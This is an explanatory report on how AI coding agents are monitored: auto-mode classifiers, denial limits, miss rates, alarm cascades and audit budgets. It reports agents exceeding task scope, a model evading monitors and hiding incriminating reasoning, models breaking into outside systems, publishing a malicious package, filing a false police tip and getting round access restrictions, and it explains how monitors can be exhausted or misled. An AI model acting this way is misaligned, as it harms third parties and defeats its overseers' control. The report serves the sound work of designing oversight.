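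Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

Auto mode is also now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Even in manual mode, a prompt about a shell command can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains, so some users will leave manual mode when they are most tired of it.

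### Denials that let the agent continue

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction not to try to get around the block. Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if no user is present.

Codex uses similar limits, stopping the current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can authorise one retry of that exact action, though the reviewer may still refuse it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval systems for coding agents, uses a similar arrangement in its tests, where the software rolls back a blocked command and returns the reason to the agent.

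False alarms cost much less when the agent can continue. If a false block ends the task, the invented company loses $200 of work. If the agent can try another way, the company pays for the retry and, in some cases, for a question to the user:

cost of a false denial = cost of the retry + (share of denials that lead to a question × $12)

In OpenAI's snapshot, three of the seven denials led to a question. At that rate, if each retry costs ten cents, a false denial would cost the invented company about $5.24. If only one denial in ten led to a question, the cost would fall to $1.30.

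The less a false block costs, the lower the threshold for blocking can be. When a false block costs $200, blocking an action is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above about 4%. When it costs $1.30, the threshold is about 0.026%, or one in 3,800. Asking a person about every suspicious action is worthwhile only above 0.3%, so between 0.026% and 0.3% the company could justify denying an action but not asking about it. This assumes that denying a dangerous action always prevents the harm.

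The limits on repeated denials make it impractical for the company to drop the reasoning stage and let the fast stage deny everything it flags, even if most retries succeeded and cost only a few cents. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, a session of 200 actions would average 17 false blocks, and about a quarter of sessions would reach 20 and return to manual approval. At 0.4%, the average would be 0.8 false blocks, and a session would almost never reach either limit by chance. False alarms tend to cluster in practice, so some sessions would still reach a limit.

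After a denial, the alternative an agent finds may be no safer. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. The upload had failed for technical reasons, but a denial could lead to the same kind of improvisation. A company should therefore check what its agents do after a denial, not only whether they finish the task. OpenAI also watches for agents that try to game the reviewer.

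Making actions reversible is another way to interrupt users less. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. Agents can see what each command changed and undo it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. They left it in place in the other three, but the user could still reject the changes at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed fewer interactions with the user.

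In the escalation rule, an undo option lowers *L*, so fewer actions are worth a review. But undoing a file change can't make a leaked password secret again, so YoloFS still prompts for permission before an agent reads sensitive files.

### Whether fewer prompts are safer

Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than permission prompts as people use them. In its experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

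Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The model rated any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

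These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 63 involved serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 63. If it also flagged 937 harmless manual sessions, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,562 harmless auto mode sessions, the share would be 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode or the number flagged, so readers can't rule this out.

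Users also choose their mode partly based on risk. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Anthropic that he leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, and checks each action himself. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for damage that scores 7 or above. But auto mode sessions may run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

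A person may not have approved every action under "manual approval", either. Nearly half of command-line users had rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and those rules still apply in manual mode. The comparison may therefore reflect prompts that users had disabled more than prompts that they read. This makes it relevant to a company whose users behave this way, but much less relevant to one that forbids such rules and limits how often its agents ask for approval.

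Other research supports asking the user before continuing. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents given harmless tasks did things outside the task's scope. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which the researchers classed as permissive, did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The products also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to asking, but it is large enough to cast doubt on any general claim that fewer prompts are safer.

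Qu and colleagues also found that Claude Code's rate of overreach rose from 0% to 17.1% when they removed a statement of what the agent was authorised to do from the instructions. They were concerned that such statements make a test too easy, but including one might help users reduce overreach without more interruptions.

### The AmPermBench stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using requests that were clear in purpose but vague about their limits. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four tasks: deleting old branches of code, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how specific they are, how many things they could affect and how important the affected system is. One asks the agent to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds similarly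 named jobs the agent must leave alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe actions, or 81%. Some of these were the classifier's mistakes, and others were actions it never saw, because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check.

| AmPermBench | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions | Safe actions blocked |
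|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier judged the action | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Project file edit, no check | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The 51 unsafe edits count as misses because auto mode allows all edits to ordinary project files. They make up 44% of the misses. So 81% is a fair measure of how well the whole system protected the user in this test, but 70.3% is the better measure of the classifier.

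Most of the unsafe edits happened because each simulated environment stored its state in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list of stored files instead. Of the 115 misses, 78 came from that kind of work. Excluding it, auto mode let through 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%. In many real systems, editing a local file wouldn't delete anything stored elsewhere. But some companies control their servers through files in a project folder, where an unchecked edit could do real damage.

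Anthropic exempts these edits because version control can reverse them. Zhong and colleagues point out that version control doesn't track files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones, and that an agent can delete the stored history. In an automated run, an edit may also take effect before anybody reviews it.

The 81% and the 70.3% cannot be compared with Anthropic's 17% miss rate. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which an employee had denied the action or someone had later flagged it. AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and more than half of its actions were unsafe. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to workload, not to an error in Anthropic's measurement. The two results suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users state what they want.

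The classifier seemed to react more to how drastic an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it. It blocked more unsafe actions on important systems than on unimportant ones, but its false alarm rate was also higher, at 34.8% compared with 9.2%. In the service-restart tasks, it often blocked restarts of live services that the user had asked for. A person who knew which services they meant could have approved these immediately. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in such cases instead of denying the action.

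For the user, the overall benefit was small. Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of about four tasks out of 128. With only one run per task, the difference could easily be luck. The test also didn't include people answering the permission prompts, so it can't show whether manual approval would have done better. The test used the April 2026 version of auto mode, before the improvements Anthropic reported in August.

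### High-stakes work

Both companies warn against relying on these systems too much. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and that testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

OpenAI also warns that Auto-review doesn't protect against a scheming model, one that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. Claude Code's exemption for project files leaves a similar gap. OpenAI recommends additional monitoring for scheming, including of the model's written reasoning.

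Some users decide for themselves which actions need human review. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks the comments Claude writes on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Anthropic that he configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Such a policy adds few prompts if the agent rarely takes these actions. Anthropic reports that only about 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API appeared to be irreversible. At the invented company, that share would mean 800 approval requests a day, costing about $9,600 in reviews and delays.

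Testers caught so few dangerous commands that the finding casts doubt on the advice to review high-stakes changes by hand. Suppose the invented company's agents sometimes delete a customer database worth $500,000, and 0.01% of these deletions are dangerous, the same rate as for the average action. If reviewers stop 80% of the dangerous deletions, a $12 review prevents $40 of harm on average. If they stop only 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, it prevents $8.50 and isn't worth its cost. A company that relies on human approval for such deletions needs to know how carefully its reviewers read the requests. A tested backup would reduce the loss even if reviewers approved requests without reading them.

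## When a selective monitor becomes always-on

A company can choose a sensible threshold for single actions and still end up with an always-on monitor, one meant to be selective that acts on nearly everything or costs as much as if it did. This can happen because small rates per action add up over a long session, because the cheap first check in a cascade escalates so often that it saves nothing, or because an alarm stays on once triggered. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to identify the cause before changing the threshold.

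### Small rates over long sessions

If a monitor flags a share *r* of actions and the flags are independent, the chance that a session of *n* actions contains at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

At the invented company, the cheap check flags about 1% of actions, and the cascade sends about 0.05% to a person.

| Actions in a session | Sessions with a flag at 1% | Sessions with a flag at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
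| 50 | 39% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 87% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Nearly all | 39% |
| 5,000 | Nearly all | 92% |

If the company lets its agents run for 5,000 actions at a time instead of 200, the cascade involves a person in 92% of sessions, up from 10%, even with the same monitor. To keep it at 10%, the company would have to cut the rate at which the cascade involves a person to about 0.002% per action.

Whether this matters depends on how long an intervention lasts. If each flag delays one action and costs $12, the daily bill depends only on the number of flags, however they are spread across sessions. If the first flag puts the rest of the session under manual approval, the share of sessions with at least one flag matters more. At a flag rate of 1% per action, half of all sessions would be under manual approval by the 69th action.

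If a session is long enough, false alarms alone will eventually reach a fixed limit on the number of flags. At auto mode's 0.4% false alarm rate, 5,000 checked actions would produce 20 false alarms on average, enough to reach Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks per session. Codex's limit of ten denials in the last 50 reviews is much less sensitive to session length, because old denials drop out of the count.

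In practice, flags tend to cluster, which lowers the share of sessions affected. Suppose the invented company's 1,000 false flags a day came in bursts of ten, each within a single session. The 100 bursts, spread over 500 sessions, would affect about 18% of sessions instead of 87%. The reviewers' workload would be the same, but the 91 or so affected sessions would average 11 flags each. To the people using those sessions, the monitor would seem to flag everything, while most of their colleagues would never notice it.

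To test for accumulation, the company can group its sessions by length and compare the share with at least one flag in each group to the share the formula predicts. If the share rises with length roughly as predicted while the rate per action stays level, the small chance of a flag on each action is adding up over long sessions. The company then needs a lower rate or interventions that end sooner. If the share is far below the prediction, flags are clustering in certain sessions. Those sessions probably have something in common, such as a tool or a type of file that the monitor misjudges, and fixing that one cause could remove hundreds of flags.

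### The break-even escalation rate

A cascade, which costs *c*₁ + *r* × *c*₂ per action, is cheaper than running the stronger check on everything only while the escalated share *r* is below

*r*\* = 1 − *c*₁ / *c*₂

The break-even escalation rate, *r*\*, is 99% if the stronger check uses a hundred times as much compute as the weaker one, and 50% if it uses only twice as much. The saving, as a share of the compute needed to run the stronger check on every action, is *r*\* − *r*, so it shrinks as the escalation rate *r* rises. A cascade with a break-even rate of 50% that escalates 40% of actions saves only a tenth of that compute, and it still lets through whatever the weaker check misses.

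At the invented company, the reviewer would run out of time long before the computing saving disappeared. The stronger check passes 5% of harmless escalations on to the reviewer. If the cheap check escalated about 3.7% of actions instead of 1%, the reviewer would receive 192 cases in a shift and be busy 80% of the time. At about 4.4%, the reviewer would be busy 95% of the time, and the average delay would be 40 minutes. The cascade would still cost over 90% less than running the stronger check on everything, so a company that looked only at its computing bill would miss the problem.

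The cascade also has a break-even rate for delay. If the checks run one after the other and take *t*₁ and *t*₂ seconds, the cascade is faster on average only while *r* is below 1 − *t*₁/*t*₂. This limit can be much lower than the one for money, because a cheap check isn't always a quick one. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured a small language model on an Nvidia B300 chip. Sharing the chip among 16 users cut the energy per token to about a third, but each user waited three times as long for a token. They also attribute more than a millisecond per token to software and hardware overhead that doesn't shrink with the model. They estimate that a chip their company is designing, but has not yet built, would return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than the B300.

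Suppose the invented company's cheaper check takes 0.4 seconds and its stronger check takes one second. Escalating only some actions then reduces the average delay if fewer than 60% are escalated, and saves money if fewer than 99% are. If 70% were escalated, the company would save 29% on computing, but its agents would wait an average of 1.1 seconds, compared with one second if every action went straight to the stronger check. Each escalated action takes 1.4 seconds, so if the company has promised to clear 95% of actions within a second, it can escalate no more than 5%. Running both checks at the same time would remove the extra wait, but the company would then pay for the stronger check on every action.

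The saving also disappears if the first check is a large model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, studied assistants that follow a person's computer use and decide when to offer help. One existing assistant runs a language model every 15 seconds by default, or 240 times an hour, even when it offers no help. If the check costs as much as the model it triggers, *r*\* is zero, and no escalation rate is low enough to save money.

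Liu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a small network that tracks how events, files and web pages connect. The network took 11 milliseconds per event, while the language-model triggers took 4 to 353 times as long. On its own, Qwen3-8B had 99% recall, so it missed almost no chances to help, but only 15% precision. When the small network chose the moments and the relevant files, precision rose to 57% and recall fell only to 97%. An unwanted offer of help is much less serious than a missed dangerous action, so these results support small triggers more for their efficiency than for their safety.

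A cascade's escalation rate should not exceed the lowest of three rates: the break-even rate for money, the break-even rate for delay, and the rate that would fill the reviewers' time.

### Alarms that stick

Some monitors keep a running score instead of judging each action separately. The score rises when something goes wrong and falls over time, and the monitor flags every action taken while the score is above a threshold. This can catch problems that no single action reveals, such as an agent that keeps trying the same failed fix. But if the score rises faster than it falls, it will eventually stay above the threshold, and the monitor will flag every action from then on.

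Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested a monitor of this kind on five recorded runs of a coding agent fixing software bugs. The monitor used a model of human emotions in which signs of trouble raised a "frustration" value between 0 and 1. One trigger fired whenever frustration was at least 0.7, and two others used thresholds on confusion and on a sum of negative emotions. In every run, frustration passed 0.7 between the 12th and 21st actions and stayed above it to the end. The three triggers fired on 39% to 83% of all actions.

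The longest runs had the highest rates, because the quiet stretch at the start was a smaller share of the total. Raising the threshold would only have delayed the first alarm, since frustration reached its maximum of 1 in every run.

Modgil later published two corrections. The replay software had given the monitor an elapsed time of zero between actions, so the score never drained. The software that interpreted the agent's actions also had no rule for lowering frustration, so it couldn't register a recovery. The firing rates still stand, but because the score could only go up, they are not evidence that the agents failed to recover.

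### How the gap between actions changes the alarm

A second paper, *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026), examines the first of those faults. It replays 20 runs, including the original five, and varies the time between actions from zero to ten minutes while keeping everything the agent did the same.

| Time between actions | Runs that reached the threshold | Median alarms per run, firing on every action above the threshold | Median alarms per run, firing only on crossing it |
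|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 19 of 20 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 seconds | 14 of 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

With one second between actions, the monitor alarmed constantly once its score reached the 0.7 threshold. With one minute between them, it was almost silent. The score lost half of its height above a resting level of 0.1 every 150 seconds, so at the threshold it would fall by about 0.003 in one second and about 0.145 in one minute. The agents' actions added between 0.015 and 0.036 each on average, which is several times the one-second loss but only a fraction of the one-minute loss.

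In five live runs with a small OpenAI model, the median gap was 1.5 seconds, well within the range where the alarm stays on. Gaps of a minute or more are plausible when an agent waits for a long build or for human approval, though Modgil didn't measure any such deployment. If that is right, a company that adds an approval step could silence its monitor without changing any settings.

Alternatively, the score can fall by a fixed amount per action instead of per second. Modgil tested a simple version that added 1 for each failed action, subtracted 0.1 after every action, never fell below zero, and fired at 1 or above. It fired on the same actions at every spacing between actions. A company can therefore tune such a monitor once and expect it to behave the same when the agent speeds up or slows down.

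The alarm still sticks when the score drains per action. Modgil's summary shows 26 alarms for this version at every spacing, in runs of only 25 to 59 actions. Between 9% and 64% of the actions in each run failed, and a score that drains by 0.1 per action keeps climbing whenever more than 10% fail. After ten failures in a row, the score would be 9 and need more than 80 clean actions to fall below the threshold. Capping the score would shorten that recovery, but the company would still need to set the drain above the normal rate of harmless failures.

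Firing only when the score crosses the threshold from below did prevent constant alarms. In Modgil's version, the trigger fires when frustration reaches 0.7 and can't fire again until frustration has dropped below 0.5. The lower reset level prevents repeated alarms when the score wavers around 0.7. The trigger fired between zero and three times per run in every test. In one live run of 32 actions, the score was above the threshold for 25 actions, but the trigger fired only once.

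Such a trigger can also stay silent for too long. If the score never falls below the reset level after the first alarm, the trigger won't fire again, even if something worse happens later in the session. A company should therefore reset the score after a person reviews the session, and keep a separate check on single dangerous actions.

Suppose the invented company's monitor used an accumulating score that passed its threshold at the 21st action of each session and stayed above it. The monitor would flag 180 of every 200 actions, or 90,000 a day, which would take 3,000 hours to review. If it flagged only the action that crossed the threshold, it would produce 500 flags a day, which would take about 17 hours to review.

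### How far to trust Modgil's results

The second paper also corrects errors in its first version. The live timings came from a simple loop running gpt-5.4-mini, not from a logging tool in Claude Code as first stated. The correlation it reported between two monitors reflected only how often the agents' actions had failed. The first version also overgeneralized about coding agents. According to the corrected version, a companion study found that a production system with stronger models acted more slowly, and in its shorter sessions the score never reached its maximum.

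Modgil is the sole author of both papers, and the 20 recorded runs all come from one coding agent's entry in one benchmark. This evidence is too limited to estimate how often deployed monitors become always-on. The finding about timing is more secure, because a much simpler score with the same 150-second half-life also changed from constant alarm to silence, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

Fewer alarms aren't necessarily better timed. Three trained annotators used the same written instructions to mark where somebody should have intervened in one 56-action run. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. No action got all three votes, and only six got two. The trigger that fired on crossings matched none of those six.

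People can also become always-on monitors if their instructions allow it. One annotator flagged 53 of the 56 actions on the first attempt, and Modgil discarded that attempt and explained the task again.

The result comes from a single run, and the annotators were judging when a struggling agent should pause, reconsider or explain itself. They might agree much more on whether a command would delete a live database. But the result is a good reason not to tune a monitor to one person's opinion of when an agent needs help. Where possible, a company should measure interventions by what happened next, such as whether the agent finished the task or the damage stopped.

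To test for a stuck alarm, the company can rescore each action flagged after a session's first alarm, ignoring the session's history. If most look harmless, the accumulated score is causing the flags. If they still look suspicious individually, the flags are clustering for some other reason. Replaying the session with longer and shorter gaps between actions then shows whether the accumulated score drains with elapsed time.

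### Watching everything on purpose

Checking every action is not a fault if the company intended it and interventions stay rare. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what people intended, in all external use of Astra that involves tools. It says this monitoring comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

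OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's own training and testing adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run a model to produce output) being monitored. The overhead varies substantially between workloads, so this figure may not apply to customers' use of Astra.

Press coverage made the share sound larger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls it "a fifth of the machine", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a fifth of a computing cluster. But if the monitored models use 100 units of compute, monitoring adds 20, which is a sixth of the combined total. This calculation also leaves out other work that training clusters do, such as updating the model.

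The system is a cascade. In the first stage, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity on every token and pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers that come before a human response: activation probes, a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. When the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

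That rule makes pausing the default in doubtful cases, but it leaves time for harm because an agent that acts every 1.5 seconds could take 1,200 actions in 30 minutes.

A system can monitor far more often than it intervenes. An earlier OpenAI system reviewed tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents, according to AI News, while LLMBase reports that about 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts that needed human review. None reached the highest severity, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. If both figures cover the same period and count similar units, people reviewed fewer than one run in 10,000.

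Monitoring only the riskiest agents requires knowing which ones they are, and OpenAI expanded its coverage after misjudging this. It had focused its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous. Then one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

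A monitor that covers every action can still miss problems. In testing, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which some of the monitors read.

A system that monitors everything can also interrupt too often. The cloud-cost company CloudZero reports that Astra's safety monitoring can show a review prompt in ChatGPT and Codex, or stop a task when software calls the model directly, and that OpenAI concedes harmless work sometimes triggers the filters. The cost of monitoring and the rate of intervention therefore need separate limits. If the invented company's agents used five cents of computing per action, a 20% monitoring overhead would cost $1,000 a day, regardless of how many actions the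 monitor interrupted. Running the company's stronger check on every action would cost the same amount.

### What to log and where to set limits

For every action, a company should log the time, the session, the score, the stages that checked it, the delay and the outcome. The limits below are examples for the invented company. Its staffing determines the limit on escalation. Most of the other limits are judgment calls that the company should revise as it collects data.

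| Measure | Sign of trouble | Invented company's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an intervention, grouped by length | The share rises with length while the rate per action stays level | 20% of sessions |
| Actions that the cheap check escalates | The rate approaches the lowest break-even point or fills the reviewers' time | 3.7% of actions |
| Delay from checks | The cascade is slower than the stronger check alone | 95% of actions cleared within a second |
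| Actions flagged after a session's first flag | The rate is far higher than before the first flag | 50% of later actions |
| Median time between actions | It changes while the monitor's settings stay the same | A twofold change in either direction |
| Planted dangerous actions caught | The share falls, or flags stop altogether | No lower than 70% |

In Modgil's replays, increasing the time between actions from 5 to 15 seconds cut the median number of alarms from 16 to 4. This interval is easy to overlook because it isn't a measure of the monitor itself. Planted cases are useful because a monitor that misses every danger and a day without danger both produce no alarms.

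The company should also log the score before applying any cool-down, a rule that blocks new alarms for a while after each one. With a five-action cool-down, a stuck trigger fires on every sixth action, or about 17% of the time. That rate looks selective even though the alarms no longer depend on what the agent is doing.

Someone has to decide in advance what happens when the system reaches a limit. If the monitor stops raising flags, an attacker can set off harmless alarms until the limit is reached and then act without being flagged. If the monitor stops every agent, the same attacker can shut down the company's work. The hypothetical company could instead pause only the affected session, keep blocking irreversible actions, and let the other agents continue while an engineer finds the cause.

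## Spending a fixed audit budget

At the invented company, one of the ten dangerous actions each day is not flagged. It goes ahead along with about 99,000 harmless ones, so the company can only find it afterwards, by auditing. Suppose the company budgets $1,000 a day to audit unflagged actions. At $2 per review, it can review 500 of them and has to choose which.

### What an audit can repair

During the day, an audit costs the invented company $2 instead of the $12 for a review beforehand, because no agent waits for it. An auditor can also see what an action led to and what happened around it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's own report, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, which would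 be hard to do in a check that has to decide on each action within a second.

However, an audit can reduce the loss only by undoing harm that is still reversible. If a share *u* of the harm is reversible, an audit prevents only *u* times as much harm as a review beforehand. For the invented company's average flagged action, a review prevents $36 of harm and costs $10 more than an audit, so auditing is the better choice if at least 72% of the harm is reversible. For a high-scoring flag, where a review prevents $240 of harm, the threshold is 96%.

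For some actions, *u* is close to zero. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic found that 15 real systems installed it and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Anthropic could notify the victims afterwards but couldn't undo the intrusion. In an April 2026 assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described its after-the-fact monitoring as a defence against "threats that we can recover from".

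An audit can still prevent later incidents. After reviewing its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The cost of finding out late

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

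The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. For the tip, that was partly luck, because a spam filter stopped it after no check at Anthropic had. If the tip had reached a detective, an audit 81 days later couldn't have recovered the time spent on it.

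A late audit also lets the same mistake happen again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests filed one visa application on a US government website in May and 19 more in August. The government had not processed any of them when they were discovered. If the same fault caused all 20, an audit that found the first application by July could have prevented the other 19. At the invented company, a fault that lets through one $5,000 mistake a day costs $35,000 if an audit finds it after a week and $405,000 if an audit finds it after 81 days.

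Audits also depend on records. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs while running outside both logging and monitoring. People noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. In another case, contractors' conversations with Claude ran for 11 months without the classifiers that block dangerous biology, and the same setting switched off the logging of flags. Anthropic had kept those transcripts, so it could run a classifier over them afterwards. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts, excluding deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

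### Random, ranked and mixed audits

If the invented company picked its 500 audits at random from the 98,991 unflagged actions, the chance of including the one dangerous action would be 500 / 98,991, or about 0.5%. Even if the auditor always recognised that action and could undo all the damage, the audits would cost $1,000 a day and save an average of only $25.

The company could instead read the 500 unflagged actions with the highest risk scores. If the monitor's scores are at all informative below the threshold, this finds more dangerous actions. Suppose the dangerous action is among the top 500 on 20% of days and among the top 400 on 18% of days. The table compares the two approaches with a mixture that audits the 400 highest-scoring actions and 100 random ones, assuming that auditors recognise every dangerous action they read.

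| Invented company's 500 daily audits | Chance of finding the dangerous action each day | Average wait for the first find | Upper bound on the rate after 30 days, if the random cases are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.5% | About 200 days | 0.02% |
| All ranked | 20% | 5 days | None |
| 400 ranked, 100 random | 18% | 5.5 days | 0.1% |

Research on controlling untrusted models likewise fixes an audit budget and uses it on the most suspicious cases. This is sensible for catching problems, but it can't show how many remain. An action ranked 501st or lower has no chance of an audit, so 500 clean results are no evidence about the other 98,491 actions. Finding problems doesn't produce a usable estimate either. If five of the top 500 were dangerous, applying that 1% rate to every unflagged action would give an absurd estimate of about 990 dangerous actions a day.

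A ranking also misses whatever its designers didn't think to look for. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview flagged two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted computing jobs in bulk, but didn't bring them to a researcher's attention. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the system's second stage focused on more catastrophic risks. Ranking by scores from the jailbreak filter that Majhi and colleagues tested would likewise have put most unfamiliar attacks near the bottom.

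When a company mixes random audits with ranked ones, the random audits can show whether the ranking misses problems. When Anthropic checked the models that monitored and graded Mythos Preview in training and testing, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and found few important misses. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't rely on the models' scores. For the invented company, moving 100 of its 500 audits from ranked to random lowers the daily chance of a find by only two percentage points.

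### What a clean sample proves

The bounds in the table come from a rule of thumb that Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If a share *p* of cases is dangerous, the chance that *n* random cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

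For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean audits, the company can rule out rates above 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.01% requires about 30,000 clean audits, which would take the invented company 60 days and cost $60,000.

Even that guarantee is weak, because at a rate of 0.01%, about ten dangerous actions would get past the monitor every day, and the company's agents only take about ten a day in total. The true figure is one a day, but showing that it is no higher would take about 300,000 audits that find nothing dangerous, or 600 days of auditing. A sample that large would probably include some dangerous actions, and the company would then need an even larger one to establish the same limit. For a monitor that misses very little, planted test cases are a much cheaper way to estimate the miss rate, provided they resemble real dangers.

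The rule also assumes the auditor recognises every dangerous case. If auditors recognise only a share *h*, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *h*). At 80%, the company needs 37,500 clean audits instead of 30,000. At 13.6%, the share Anthropic's testers recognised, it needs about 220,000. A model acting as auditor can also be misled. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found they would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the whole environment as a simulation.

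Each of the *n* cases must also be a separate random draw. Auditing 150 whole sessions of 200 actions covers 30,000 actions, but problems tend to cluster within sessions, so *n* should be 150. If all 150 sessions are clean, the auditor can safely conclude that fewer than 2% of sessions contain a problem.

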